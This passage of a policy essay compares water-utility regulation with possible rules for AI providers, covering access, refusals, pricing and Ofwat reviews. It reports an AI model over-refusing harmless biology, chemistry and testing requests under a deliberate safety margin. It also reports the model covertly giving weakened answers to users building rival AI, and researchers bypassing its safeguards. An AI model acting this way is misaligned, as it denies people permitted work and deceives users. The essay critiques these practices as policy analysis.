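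Parliament addressed this rule to the regulator and the minister, so an AI statute should add a matching condition to each provider's permission. The rule also covers only charges and would need to be broader, because an AI provider can charge two customers the same price and still favour one with faster responses, higher usage limits or earlier access to a new model.

### Sharing out water in a drought

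Despite its supply duties, a company that expects a serious water shortage can ban certain uses of a hosepipe without asking anyone's permission. In 1991 it could ban only watering private gardens and washing private cars. The UK Parliament has since extended the list to eleven uses, including filling paddling pools and cleaning patios, but the company cannot add to it. The company must announce the date and area of the ban and reduce any charges for the banned use. It can also make exceptions for particular groups of users or times of day.

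Stricter measures need approval from outside the company. As 6 Pump Court's *Environmental Law News Update* (2026) explains, a ban on non-essential business uses, such as mechanical car washes, requires an order from the minister. An emergency order can even allow the company to supply people from standpipes in the street, but only if the shortage is likely to harm an area's economic or social well-being. Each company must also publish a drought plan in advance.

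Eight English companies had hosepipe bans in 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Why do we have temporary use (hosepipe) bans during a drought?* (2025, updated this year). It cites research that bans reduce the water entering the network by 3 to 5%. Individual companies have reported falls in demand of 9 or 10%, but they do not separate the effect of the ban from that of publicity about the drought. In the agency's survey, 78% of people thought the bans were fair. One likely reason is that everyone in the area loses the same inessential uses, however much they pay.

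### When supplying is dangerous

A household can do very little harm to strangers with tap water, and the main exception is contamination. Section 75 lets the company cut off the supply at once in an emergency if a customer's faulty plumbing could send dirty water back into the water main. The company must then tell the customer, as soon as it reasonably can, what to repair before the water comes back on. In less urgent cases it must give at least seven days' notice, and if the repairs turn out to have been unnecessary, the company pays for them.

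Section 75 is a useful but limited precedent for refusing AI customers. It allows a water company to disconnect a customer but does not require it to. It also deals with faults in plumbing, which an engineer can inspect, whereas the danger from a frontier model often depends on what the customer intends. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask the model to find a weakness in the same software.

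Anthropic dealt with this in April 2026 by withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave it, through Project Glasswing, to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

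That is good evidence that selective access can bring large benefits. The programme also meant that Anthropic decided which companies got a head start, and a security firm outside it had to compete with CrowdStrike and Cisco, which were in it.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened each request. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

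Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some customers were affected much more than others. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a biologist would regularly run into safeguards that a novelist might never notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several professional testing organisations could not evaluate the model fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

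Much of this over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks anyway, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. A statute that punished providers only for supplying the wrong people would encourage them to widen this margin. The regulator should therefore measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

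### The argument for open access

The strongest complaint about refusals concerns business customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell model access to software companies and also make applications that compete with them. These customers paid more than $37 billion for access in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

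Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a tool for writing code with AI. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a firm that was about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid such cutoffs. They want model providers treated somewhat like common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve everyone on fair terms. A provider could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to build copies of their products.

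In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania also consider a stronger remedy, structural separation, which would bar a company from a neighbouring line of business. A cloud company, for example, could not also sell AI models. They argue that this is easier to enforce than a fairness rule, because a regulator only has to check which businesses the company is in, rather than how it treats each customer.

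That advantage is smaller for models and applications, because the boundary between them is unclear. ChatGPT is an application, but OpenAI also uses it to learn how to improve the underlying model. A fairness rule is a better starting point, with separation reserved for a company that keeps breaking the rule. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, suggests utility-style rules only for cloud infrastructure. Those rules would protect developers that rent computing power but would not have helped Windsurf.

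*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, compares the most capable models to electricity infrastructure. It focuses on safety and jobs, and cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The warning supports public control of AI companies but counts against a duty to supply everybody, because AI providers, unlike electricity companies, would have to ask what customers will do with the service.

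One of providers' three main replies to the case for open access is freedom of contract, since businesses normally choose their customers. This argument is persuasive when the customer has good alternatives, and Windsurf had some. Ramzanali and Wheeler themselves mention that Cursor, a competing tool, lets users choose among many models. But a company whose customers expect the best model can lose them within weeks if it loses access to that model, so the notice period matters nearly as much as the right of access.

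The second reply is that a developer required to sell every new model to its rivals might keep the best ones for its own applications, leaving outsiders with less access than before. A drafter can reduce this risk by applying the rule only to models that the developer already sells to other businesses. The developer could still withhold a model from all other businesses, but it would lose a great deal of revenue.

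The third is safety, which can be both a real reason and an excuse. Originally, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to people who asked for help building frontier AI, without telling them. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised within a day of the launch and promised to make the safeguards visible.

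Goldman quoted critics including Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their research spending. Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research. Anthropic may well have been worried about reckless developers, but the restriction also held back its competitors, and users could not tell when it applied.

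### A rule for AI providers

A drafter could combine the two duties in six steps.

1. **Publish an access policy.** The provider lists its services, the checks for each and the uses it forbids. It tells users whenever it refuses a request or substitutes a weaker model.
2. **Refuse only on listed grounds.** These are unpaid bills or fraud, a security breach, a legal prohibition, a credible risk of serious harm, and a shortage of capacity. Competing with the provider is not on the list.
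3. **Treat comparable customers equally.** This covers speed, usage limits and release dates as well as price. Customers are comparable if they use similar amounts and pose similar risks, and the provider's own applications count as customers.
4. **Give reasons.** Within two working days of closing an account, the provider explains why and, as in section 75, what the customer can do to get it back. It may keep back details that would help an attacker, but must show them to the regulator.
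5. **Allow a fast appeal.** The regulator decides within ten working days. Until then an existing customer keeps ordinary access, unless the ground is serious harm. The provider has to justify its refusal, as a water company must when it turns down a factory.
6. **Keep dangerous capabilities in a separate tier.** Here the provider *must* refuse anyone who has not passed the checks, and the applicant has to show a legitimate need and adequate security. If the provider admits some customers, it must accept applications from others and judge them by the same published criteria.

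The appeal has to be limited to decisions about accounts, because there would be far too many individual refusals to review. A service that diverted 4% of its ten million daily sessions would produce 400,000 possible appeals a day. For individual refusals, the regulator should instead test samples and publish how often the classifiers block harmless requests.

"Serious harm" also needs a more exact test. Anthropic has proposed one for judging jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to the tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion matters most for access, because refusing a customer protects nobody if a free model gives the same help.

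### Trying the rule on hard cases

This rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf over a possible sale to its competitor OpenAI. Anthropic could still have forbidden Windsurf to train a model on Claude's answers, as long as it applied the same ban to similar customers.

It is harder to decide whether a provider should have to help a rival laboratory build its next model. Such sales would help laboratories that are behind keep up with a leader whose own AI is speeding up its research, and so make a lasting monopoly less likely. They would also speed up frontier AI development at more laboratories, some of them careless. The regulator should decide whether this kind of help belongs in the dangerous tier, because a provider has too much to gain from saying that it does. If the regulator puts it there, the provider's own research teams should have to meet the same security conditions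 as an outside applicant. Otherwise, the provider should treat the rival like any ordinary customer.

The CMA would handle competition, and the AI regulator should first decide within the ten days whether the claimed danger is real. If the danger is not real, the refusal ends, and the CMA can look into whether the provider has been treating rivals unfairly.

A **security researcher** needs exactly the abilities that a provider should withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, which security professionals can now apply for instead of being invited. At higher levels, the model blocks fewer requests and the checks are stricter. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), on a Korean developers' forum, individuals can apply for the level that covers defensive work such as analysing malicious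 software. Only organisations can apply for the next level, which covers simulated attacks on a client's systems. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data.

With this, Anthropic came close to step six within six months of the first restricted release. The rule would add an appeal and a right to reasons, and would make Anthropic justify excluding all individuals from the second level. Caution is reasonable, since an organisation usually has contracts, insurance and colleagues who might notice misuse. But a freelance tester with a good record and a client's written consent may be no riskier than a small firm, and a university or professional body could vouch for them.

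For ordinary services, the provider could accept small anonymous accounts and ask for identification as a customer's use grows or the risk rises, much as compute providers might check their largest customers. Customers who will not identify themselves could not use the dangerous tier. The provider could not refuse customers just for being foreign unless a law required it.

A government can impose such a law suddenly. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using both new models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone.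 Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so by its own account the bypass had added little. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government kept the option of reimposing them, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

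In that episode, every English customer counted as foreign. An English statute could not have kept Fable 5 running against an American order, and step two would have excused Anthropic for obeying it. The statute could require the provider to warn customers, refund them and move them to an older model. It should also require a British minister or regulator who orders a suspension to give reasons and allow a prompt appeal, a standard Washington did not meet. American providers may in any case start checking where their users come from. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such controls.

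Anthropic rationed scarce computing power by price when it launched Fable 5. Customers who paid by use got full access, but subscribers had the model included for only two weeks, after which they would have to buy credits until there was enough capacity. Rationing by price is quick and discourages waste, but a hospital on a fixed budget could lose access while a company generating advertisements kept it.

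A provider could instead publish a shortage plan modelled on a drought plan. It would first restrict uses that can wait, such as large overnight jobs, and restrict emergency services and hospitals last. Subscribers would get a partial refund, as water customers do when a ban covers something they have paid for. The provider could take the first steps alone, but would need the regulator's approval before cutting off whole classes of business.

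The plan must also cover the provider's own research, which can use more computing power than its customers do. Suppose a company devotes 70% of its machines to research and 30% to customers, then loses a tenth of its capacity. Customers lose a third of their service if they bear the whole loss, but only a tenth if research shares it in proportion. Safety testing should be exempt from the cuts because providers still need to look for faults during a shortage.

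Sharing out existing machines will not end a shortage. Sitaraman and Narechania would require chip companies to serve customers equally, but only while chips are scarce. Expansion could be funded on the model of the water Act's rule on new mains. Customers who want guaranteed capacity could promise to cover the provider's losses if they use too little of it.

### Which duties need a natural monopoly

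The duty that depends most on natural monopoly is to supply everyone and keep building until there is enough. A water company can accept it because its captive customers will probably repay the cost of a new main. Sitaraman and Narechania describe another reason to limit entry when the law requires universal service, which is that newcomers would otherwise take the customers who are cheap to serve and leave the expensive ones to the company with the duty. An AI provider with several rivals lacks this protection. If it had to build a data centre for anyone who asked, its customers might move to a better model before it had recovered the cost.

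Equal treatment of competitors requires much less. It makes sense when a provider has enough market power that customers would struggle to replace it, and also sells applications that compete with theirs. Sitaraman and Narechania apply these remedies to oligopolies as well as monopolies. A small provider should be free to pick its business customers, since they can easily go elsewhere.

A provider must give notice, reasons and a fast appeal when it cuts off a customer who depends on its service, even in a competitive market. A hospital may have chosen its AI provider from a dozen good ones, but once its staff and software rely on that model, losing it overnight is dangerous. The duty to refuse doesn't depend on the market either. A start-up with 200 customers has no power over prices, but if its model can help someone design a virus, it must still refuse customers who would use it for that.

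## Setting prices

A right to be supplied is worth little if the supplier can charge whatever it likes, so water regulation also limits prices. The power to do so comes from Condition B, one of the conditions that the UK Parliament allowed ministers and the regulator to attach to an appointment. The Water Industry Act itself does not contain the price formula.

Ofwat's *Severn Trent Water Consolidated Appointment* (2021) lets Ofwat limit the company's charges or its revenue. The company must set its charges to comply and give Ofwat the information it needs. Ofwat sets separate limits for water resources, the water network, the sewerage network, sewage sludge and retail services. Each limit lasts five years, except that the retail limit may cover a shorter period. If Ofwat misses its deadline for a review, the final year's limit stays in force until Ofwat finishes the review.

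Between reviews, the company can ask for a new limit if events have a "substantial adverse effect" on its business, and either side can reopen the limit when, for example, the law changes.

Putting the method in a condition makes it easy to update without a new Act. The limit in Condition B, for instance, followed the Retail Prices Index (RPI) until 2020 and now follows a newer measure of inflation. But this also means Parliament never votes on the method that largely determines the nation's water bills.

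### From inflation plus K to a revenue allowance

At privatisation, the limit on price rises was a single percentage. A minister explained in Hansard (1992) that a company could not raise its main charges in any year by more than RPI inflation plus K, a number specific to that company. With inflation at 4% and K at 5, charges of £200 one year could rise to at most £218 the next. Ministers set the first K factors, and the Director General set those that applied from 1995.

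The economist Stephen Littlechild recommended limiting prices rather than profits. Under a profit limit, a company that saves £10 million has to give it all back. Under a price limit, it keeps the saving until the next review, so it has a reason to look for more. In most privatised industries, the formula was inflation minus X, where X was the saving the regulator expected. Water companies also had a backlog of investment to pay for, so their formula was inflation plus K. According to the World Bank, K was equivalent to minus X plus Q, where Q was the cost of meeting quality targets.

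The first price limits were too generous. *Incentive regulation in water* (Booker, 2013), written by an Ofwat official before the 1999 review, reports that charges rose by about 5% a year above inflation while annual investment went from £1 billion to £3.5 billion. Returns were around 13%, although Ofwat later put the cost of capital at 5 to 6%. Ministers badly wanted the share sale to succeed, and they had relied on the companies' cost estimates, which consulting engineers checked and reduced. At the 1994 review, the Director General cut the annual increase to about 1% above inflation.

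Like the water regulator, an AI regulator would start at a disadvantage, because only the developers know what it costs to build a frontier model. Those costs would also be harder to check than the cost of a reservoir, since engineers had been building reservoirs for a century and could tell when an estimate was too high.

Ofwat now works out how much revenue each company needs:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation of the capital value + (capital value × allowed return) ± adjustments for performance

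The regulatory capital value is Ofwat's figure for the capital invested in the company. Severn Trent's *Regulatory Capital Value (RCV)* explains that the figure rises each year with inflation and new investment, and falls with depreciation. Frontier Economics' *RCV run-off and the "pay as you go" ratio* (2025) traces the starting figure to the companies' stock-market value just after privatisation, not the cost of the pipes, and notes that the RCV is still only a fraction of what the assets are worth.

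A hypothetical company might have a capital value of £10 billion, an allowed return of 4%, depreciation of 4.5% and operating costs of £700 million.

| Part of the allowance | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | | £700m |
| Depreciation | 4.5% of £10bn | £450m |
| Return | 4% of £10bn | £400m |
| **Allowed revenue** | | **£1,550m** |

If the company serves three million households and nobody else, the average bill is about £517. Adding a £1 billion reservoir to the capital value would cost customers only £85 million in its first full year (£45 million of depreciation and £40 million of return), because they pay for it over decades. But raising the allowed return by one percentage point would add £100 million a year straight away.

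Investors accept slow repayment because they are meant to be fully compensated for waiting. Ofwat's *Position Statement on return on RCV calculations in the PR24 financial model* (2023) calls this principle present value neutrality: future depreciation and returns, discounted at the allowed return, should equal the capital value. Suppose investors put in £100 at an allowed return of 4% and get half of that capital back in each of the next two years. They receive £54 in the first year (£50 plus 4% of £100) and £52 in the second (£50 plus 4% of the remaining £50). Discounted at 4%, those payments are worth £51.92 and £48.08 today, which add up to £100.

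Since its 2009 review, Ofwat has calculated "depreciation" using a run-off rate, a percentage of the capital value that need not match how fast pipes wear out. Since 2014 it has also combined operating and capital spending, charging part of the total to customers immediately and adding the rest to the capital value. Frontier Economics complains that Ofwat has used both the run-off rate and this split to keep current bills down, leaving later customers to pay. The Cunliffe review recommended that the new regulator consider tying the run-off rate more closely to how fast the assets actually wear out.

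### Learning from the neighbours' costs

The regulator also has to decide how much a company *should* spend. In comparative regulation, it works this out mainly from what the other companies spend.

Suppose four similar companies spend £100, £110, £125 and £140 a year to serve a household, and the regulator allows each of them £110. The most expensive company has to cut its costs by £30 or let its shareholders cover the difference, while the cheapest keeps £10. A company gains little by inflating its own costs, because its allowance depends mostly on what the other companies spend.

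Ofwat's real comparison uses statistical models that try to allow for differences between areas. In the 2024 review, it expected companies to match a company three quarters of the way up the range from least to most efficient. It also expected even the best companies to become 1% more efficient each year. The CMA later reduced this to 0.7% for the companies that disputed their limits.

This method needs many companies doing much the same job. The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) adjusted the models for regional wages and energy costs, then considered seven further claims that the models had missed a company's special circumstances. It accepted three, including the extra cost of treating wastewater on the coast. To estimate such an effect, a regulator needs several coastal companies and several inland ones, and even 16 companies is a small sample.

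There are only about four substantial providers of closed frontier models, so any benchmark would rest on one or two of them, and a single merger or misleading set of accounts could change every provider's price limit. If one provider spends twice as much on research as another, its accounts will not show whether it is wasting money or about to make a breakthrough.

Comparing companies can also hide neglect that they all share, because none looks unusual. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025) found that companies were replacing 0.14% of their water mains a year, although Ofwat had allowed money for 0.4%. At that pace, replacing the whole network would take 700 years. In AI, the equivalent would be neglecting safety testing and security. A developer that cut spending on both would look efficient, and the regulator might then reduce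 the other developers' allowances to match.

### The 2024 review

Ofwat began publishing its plans for the latest review in December 2020, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, and set the price limits in December 2024. The final methodology ran to more than 60 documents and about 2,000 pages, and investors told the National Audit Office that it was hard to understand.

Ofwat allowed the industry to spend £104 billion between 2025 and 2030, up from £62 billion in the previous five years. The law firm Slaughter and May divides this into £60 billion for running and maintaining existing services and £44 billion for improvements, about four times the previous allowance for improvements. Ofwat set the allowed return at 4.03% above inflation. That figure combines a 5.1% return on shareholders' money with 3.15% on debt, with debt making up 55% of the total (0.45 × 5.1 + 0.55 × 3.15), according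 to Ofwat's announcement, republished by Water Online. Before inflation, the average household bill would rise by £157, or 36%, over the five years.

Five companies asked the CMA to reset their price limits, seeking £2.7 billion on top of the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed them. In March 2026 the CMA allowed them an extra £463 million, which was 17% of what they asked for and less than the £556 million it had provisionally proposed. It raised the allowed return to 4.20%, mainly because interest rates had risen, and the higher return accounted for over half of the extra revenue. The CMA's *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies* puts the average increase in their customers' bills at 2.2%, on top of the 24% increase already in Ofwat's decision.

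| Company | Bill in 2024–25 | Ofwat's limit | Company's request | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglian | £491 | £591 | £649 | £602 |
| Northumbrian | £422 | £488 | £515 | £488 |
| South East (water only) | £232 | £274 | £322 | £284 |
| Southern | £420 | £620 | £710 | £641 |
| Wessex | £508 | £594 | £642 | £614 |

The last three columns are yearly averages for 2025 to 2030 at 2022–23 prices. The CMA's figures include small changes that Ofwat made after its original decision. Northumbrian got £9 million less revenue than Ofwat's updated limit would have given it, so disputing a limit carries some risk. Thames Water also rejected its limit, but paused its dispute while it negotiated a rescue.

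The CMA's check is worth having, but this procedure is far too slow for AI. Ofwat took four years and the CMA another twelve months. The government's white paper proposes replacing the CMA's full redeterminations with appeals, which are usually limited to whether the regulator made a mistake. That should shorten the final stage somewhat, but not Ofwat's four years.

### Investment, debt and dividends

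Price regulation has brought a lot of investment into water, but service has not improved to match. The National Audit Office found no significant improvement since 2015–16 in burst mains, supply interruptions or pollution incidents. Companies spent 12% more than their allowances in the four years to March 2024. Their average return on shareholders' capital was 2.78%, against the 4.19% Ofwat had expected. In 2023–24, ten of the 16 companies did not earn enough to cover their interest payments.

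Critics blame the owners. *The context and consequences of OFWAT's price plan for 2025-30*, a Public Services International Research Unit paper hosted by the campaign group We Own It, reports that the companies have paid more than £83 billion in dividends since 1989, at 2023–24 prices. It also reports that shareholders have reduced their original stake by over £9 billion, and that the companies, which were privatised without debt, now owe almost £70 billion.

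The £83 billion is roughly £2.4 billion a year. Whether that is excessive depends on how much the shareholders had at stake, so the National Audit Office reports dividends as a share of equity. They averaged 9% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 3.5% over the next four years. These figures are consistent with the critics' total, which looks enormous because it adds up 35 years of payments, even though the recent ones look quite ordinary as a percentage of equity.

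Neither measure shows what the owners earned. Dividends leave out the rise in a company's value, which follows inflation, and that omission understates the owners' gain. Dividends can also overstate the gain, because a water company may pay them to a parent company that uses the money to pay interest on its own loans. A fairer measure would add dividends to the growth in the owners' stake, subtract any new money they put in, and compare the result with the amount they had at risk.

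The debt figure needs similar care, because a company that borrows £1 billion to build a treatment works gains an asset, while one that borrows it to pay a dividend gains only the debt. Suppose the company with the £10 billion capital value owes £5.5 billion, which leaves £4.5 billion of equity. An unexpected loss of £500 million would reduce that equity by 11%. If the company had first borrowed another £2 billion to pay its owners, equity would be £2.5 billion and the same loss would reduce it by 20%.

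Ofwat's method gives owners some reason to borrow. It sets the return for an imaginary company with 55% debt, and lets each real company arrange its own finances and keep any gain. According to Ofwat's evidence in the CMA's *Final decision volume 5*, the median large company gained 1.4% on its regulated equity from financing between 2020 and 2024, helped by high inflation. Most companies lost money against their allowances for running the service and recovered part of the loss through cheaper debt and lower tax.

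Water would still be expensive to finance if companies stopped paying dividends. According to the Research Unit's figures, Dŵr Cymru, the Welsh company, pays no dividends, yet its financing costs take 41% of customers' bills, the same share as at Thames Water. The Research Unit proposes public ownership, under which it expects borrowing to cost much less. If an AI statute kept private owners, a regulator that promised steady revenue should limit debt from the first day, because such a promise makes lenders more willing to lend.

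### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion to develop a model and $5 billion a year to run it, and its investors want a 15% return because the business is risky. The regulator has to decide how many years the model will last.

| First-year allowance | Five-year life | One-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $5.00bn | $5.00bn |
| Depreciation | $0.60bn | $3.00bn |
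| Return at 15% | $0.45bn | $0.45bn |
| **Allowed revenue** | **$6.05bn** | **$8.45bn** |

If the regulator assumes the model will stay useful for five years, but a better one makes it worthless after twelve months, the developer never recovers $2.4 billion. If the regulator assumes one year, first-year customers pay 40% more than they would under the five-year assumption. If the model then stays useful for five years, those customers will have paid for the whole model, and later customers will pay only its running cost.

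The regulator could instead pay investors for the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model becomes worthless after a year. The expected loss is half of $2.4 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is 40% of the original investment. The allowed return for that year would have to be 55% instead of 15%, and allowed revenue would be $7.25 billion. The required return is very sensitive to the odds, and would be 79% if the chance of replacement were 80%. No regulator could defend such numbers for long, because they depend on guessing when a rival will release a better model.

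Five years is far too long, because customers move to newer models within months. A water main can last so long that an error of ten years in its expected life changes this year's bill only slightly.

A water regulator can also correct its mistakes later. Condition B allows a company to collect certain shortfalls from future customers, who have no other supplier. An AI regulator could let a developer add the missing $2.4 billion to the price of its next model, but a competitor with no old losses to recover would charge less, and customers would leave. Without a monopoly, the developer couldn't be sure of collecting the money the regulator had allowed.

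### What would the limit apply to?

Water companies sell water by the cubic metre, and a cubic metre in 2030 will be much like one today. AI developers mostly charge business customers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and the value of a token changes with every model.

Goldstein and Salib use OpenAI's pricing to show how fast prices can fall. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, in August 2025, $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, an eightfold drop. Goldstein and Salib date the higher price to January 2025, but o3 went on general sale that April, so the fall was even faster than they say. Most of the drop came in June, when OpenAI cut the price of o3 itself to $2.

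The price per token can still be a poor guide to what a task costs, because newer models often reason at length before they answer and the customer pays for that text too. If the price per token falls by a factor of eight but each task takes four times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. A developer could also easily evade a limit on the price per token by making its model produce more text. A limit on the price per completed task would require the regulator to define the task and judge whether the model had completed it.

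Setting K would be close to guesswork. Water K factors of 1 or 5 were already hard to get right, and K would have to be around minus 65 if AI prices fell as fast as the cost of training a model to a given standard, which halves about every eight months. After five years the price would be about half of one per cent of its starting level. An error of a few months in the halving time would by then leave the price limit several times too high or too low.

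A developer whose price is fixed can also save money within the period by lowering quality, either by having the model reason less or by quietly passing easy questions to a smaller one. Water companies have the same incentive, which is why Ofwat reduces their revenue when they miss targets for leaks and supply interruptions. But an AI regulator would have to rewrite its targets with each release, while Ofwat can use the same ones for five years.

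The costs are also difficult to assign to individual products. One research programme may improve a developer's chatbot, its coding tool and the model it sells to other companies. If the regulator limited the price of only one product, the developer would have a strong incentive to assign as much of the research cost as possible to that product.

Customers in many countries share these costs too. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion a year on research and earns 4% of its revenue in England. An English regulator might allow it to recover 4% of that spending, or $480 million, from English customers. The regulator could also allow nothing, and the developer might well stay, because selling at any price above running cost is better than not selling. Customers elsewhere would then pay for research that English customers use for free. If every country did this, customers would no longer fund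 the research for the next model.

Finally, paying a return on capital rewards a company for having more of it. If the regulator allows 15% and investors would have accepted 12%, each unnecessary $1 billion in the capital value earns the owners an extra $30 million in the first year. Utility economists call this kind of overinvestment gold-plating. Booker used the word for the companies' 1994 investment plans, calling them bids for money to carry out "dubious improvements". An engineer can tell a regulator whether a town needs a second reservoir, but it would be much harder to judge whether a developer needed a second training run. At present, competition discourages waste because developers that overspend lose their own investors' money.

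### Would price control slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib think regulating AI's prices and quality like a utility's would be a "disaster", even if AI were a natural monopoly. A government would have to specify the product itself, or invite companies to bid to supply what it had specified. Either way, officials would be choosing the direction of research when the best scientists cannot agree on it. They argue that it is better to do "nothing, at least for now", because followers soon compete away high profits at the frontier. They object to remedies for market power but support regulating serious risks such as biological weapons.

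They also imagine a future in which price limits would be pointless. By 2045, four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, but competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery chain's. A regulator could then lower prices by only 1% before the companies made a loss.

The water industry's record partly supports them. A price limit rewards a company for finding a cheaper way to provide the same service, and much less for inventing a new one. Ofwat eventually set up a separate fund to encourage innovation. The weaker reward for inventing new services matters less in water, where customers mainly want a clean and reliable supply, than in AI, where much of the value comes from models doing things that earlier ones could not.

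But Goldstein and Salib's case depends on rivals staying close behind the leader. If one developer's lead compounds until no rival can come within two years of it, its high profits are no longer a temporary reward, and it has less reason to hurry. That would be too little competition under Aghion and Howitt's account of innovation, which Goldstein and Salib rely on.

Suppose a price limit would save a monopolist's customers $20 billion of the $100 billion they pay it each year, but would also reduce research, so that every improvement arrives a year late. If each year's improvements are worth $60 billion to customers, the limit costs them three times what it saves. If the monopolist has become complacent and its improvements are worth only $10 billion a year, customers are better off with the limit. The case for price control therefore depends on how fast the monopolist is improving its models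 as well as on how much it charges.

A regulator could avoid some of this trade-off by limiting only the prices of older models, say those on sale for more than a year. The developer would keep its full profit on new models. While competition lasts, the limit would rarely matter, because open-weight models of similar quality would already have pushed the price of a year-old model below it. It would take effect only if competitors had fallen far behind, which is when customers would need it. The regulator would also have to make the developer keep each model on sale for a minimum period, perhaps two years. Otherwise the developer could escape the limit by withdrawing the old model and leaving customers only the new one.

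Even this should wait for evidence of a durable monopoly. Parliament could put the power in the Act but let the regulator use it only after, for example, two consecutive half-yearly market tests with no rival within 18 months of the leader.

### Narrower tools

Four less drastic tools could deal with most of the pricing problems AI customers have now, without requiring the regulator to set model prices.

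**Published tariffs.** Condition B lets Ofwat require a company to publish certain charges and keep to them for a stated period. AI providers already publish many of their prices, but large customers negotiate privately. A regulator could require providers to publish their standard prices, usage limits and discount terms, and to give 30 days' notice of price increases. Providers should disclose private contracts only to the regulator. With only a few big sellers, publishing them would let each seller see exactly what the others charge, which would make it easier for all of them to keep prices high.

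**Separate accounts.** Suppose a developer charges a rival $8 a month per user for access to its model, and sells its own app for $10. If running an app costs another $3, the rival must charge $11 to break even and cannot compete. The developer's app would also lose $1 per user if it paid the same $8, but combined accounts hide that loss among the profits from selling access. Separate accounts for computing power, model access and apps would reveal the loss and give the regulator the evidence to enforce equal treatment of rivals. The accounts would still depend on how the developer divided its research costs among them, but a regulator looking for unfair treatment can tolerate rougher figures than one setting a price.

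**Limits on exit charges.** Under this rule, a cloud company could charge a departing customer no more than it costs to move the data. The European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, goes further and bans switching charges from January 2027. A limit would mainly benefit ordinary businesses. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving five million gigabytes costs $250,000, which might deter a medium-sized firm from switching but would not deter a frontier developer. A frontier developer is tied to its supplier because it has promised to spend billions of dollars there over several years. The regulator should be slow to cancel those promises, because cloud companies rely on them to finance new data centres.

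**A dispute procedure for computing power** would help smaller developers and university laboratories that cannot find a reasonable price for the machines they need. Under water law, the regulator already settles the price when one company buys in bulk from another. The water method also suits data centres better than AI models, because the equipment lasts for years and an hour on a given chip is a fairly standard unit.

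Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 and last five years, running it costs $4,000 a year, and investors need a 12% return. The first-year cost is $16,800, made up of $8,000 of depreciation, $4,800 of return and $4,000 of running costs. If customers use the chip for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about $2.40 an hour. If the chip lasts only three years, the figure is about $3.16. The regulator would still have to guess how long the chip will last, but a wrong guess would change the price by about a third, whereas the same mistake about an AI model could cost the developer most of its investment.

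The procedure should be open only to customers who have tried at least two other suppliers, and should end within 60 days. An arbitrator could ask each side to name a price and then choose one of the two, which discourages extreme offers. Recent contracts for similar machines would be the main evidence, with the cost calculation as a check. In a shortage, the going rate may be well above cost. The arbitrator should let the provider charge that rate for newly built capacity, so as not to discourage construction.

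## Setting and checking quality and safety standards

A price limit can tempt a company to let its service get worse, so water law also sets quality standards. The drinking water standards have worked fairly well but the sewage standards have not, although many of the same companies provide both services. Comparing the two helps show what an AI statute should copy.

### Testing drinking water

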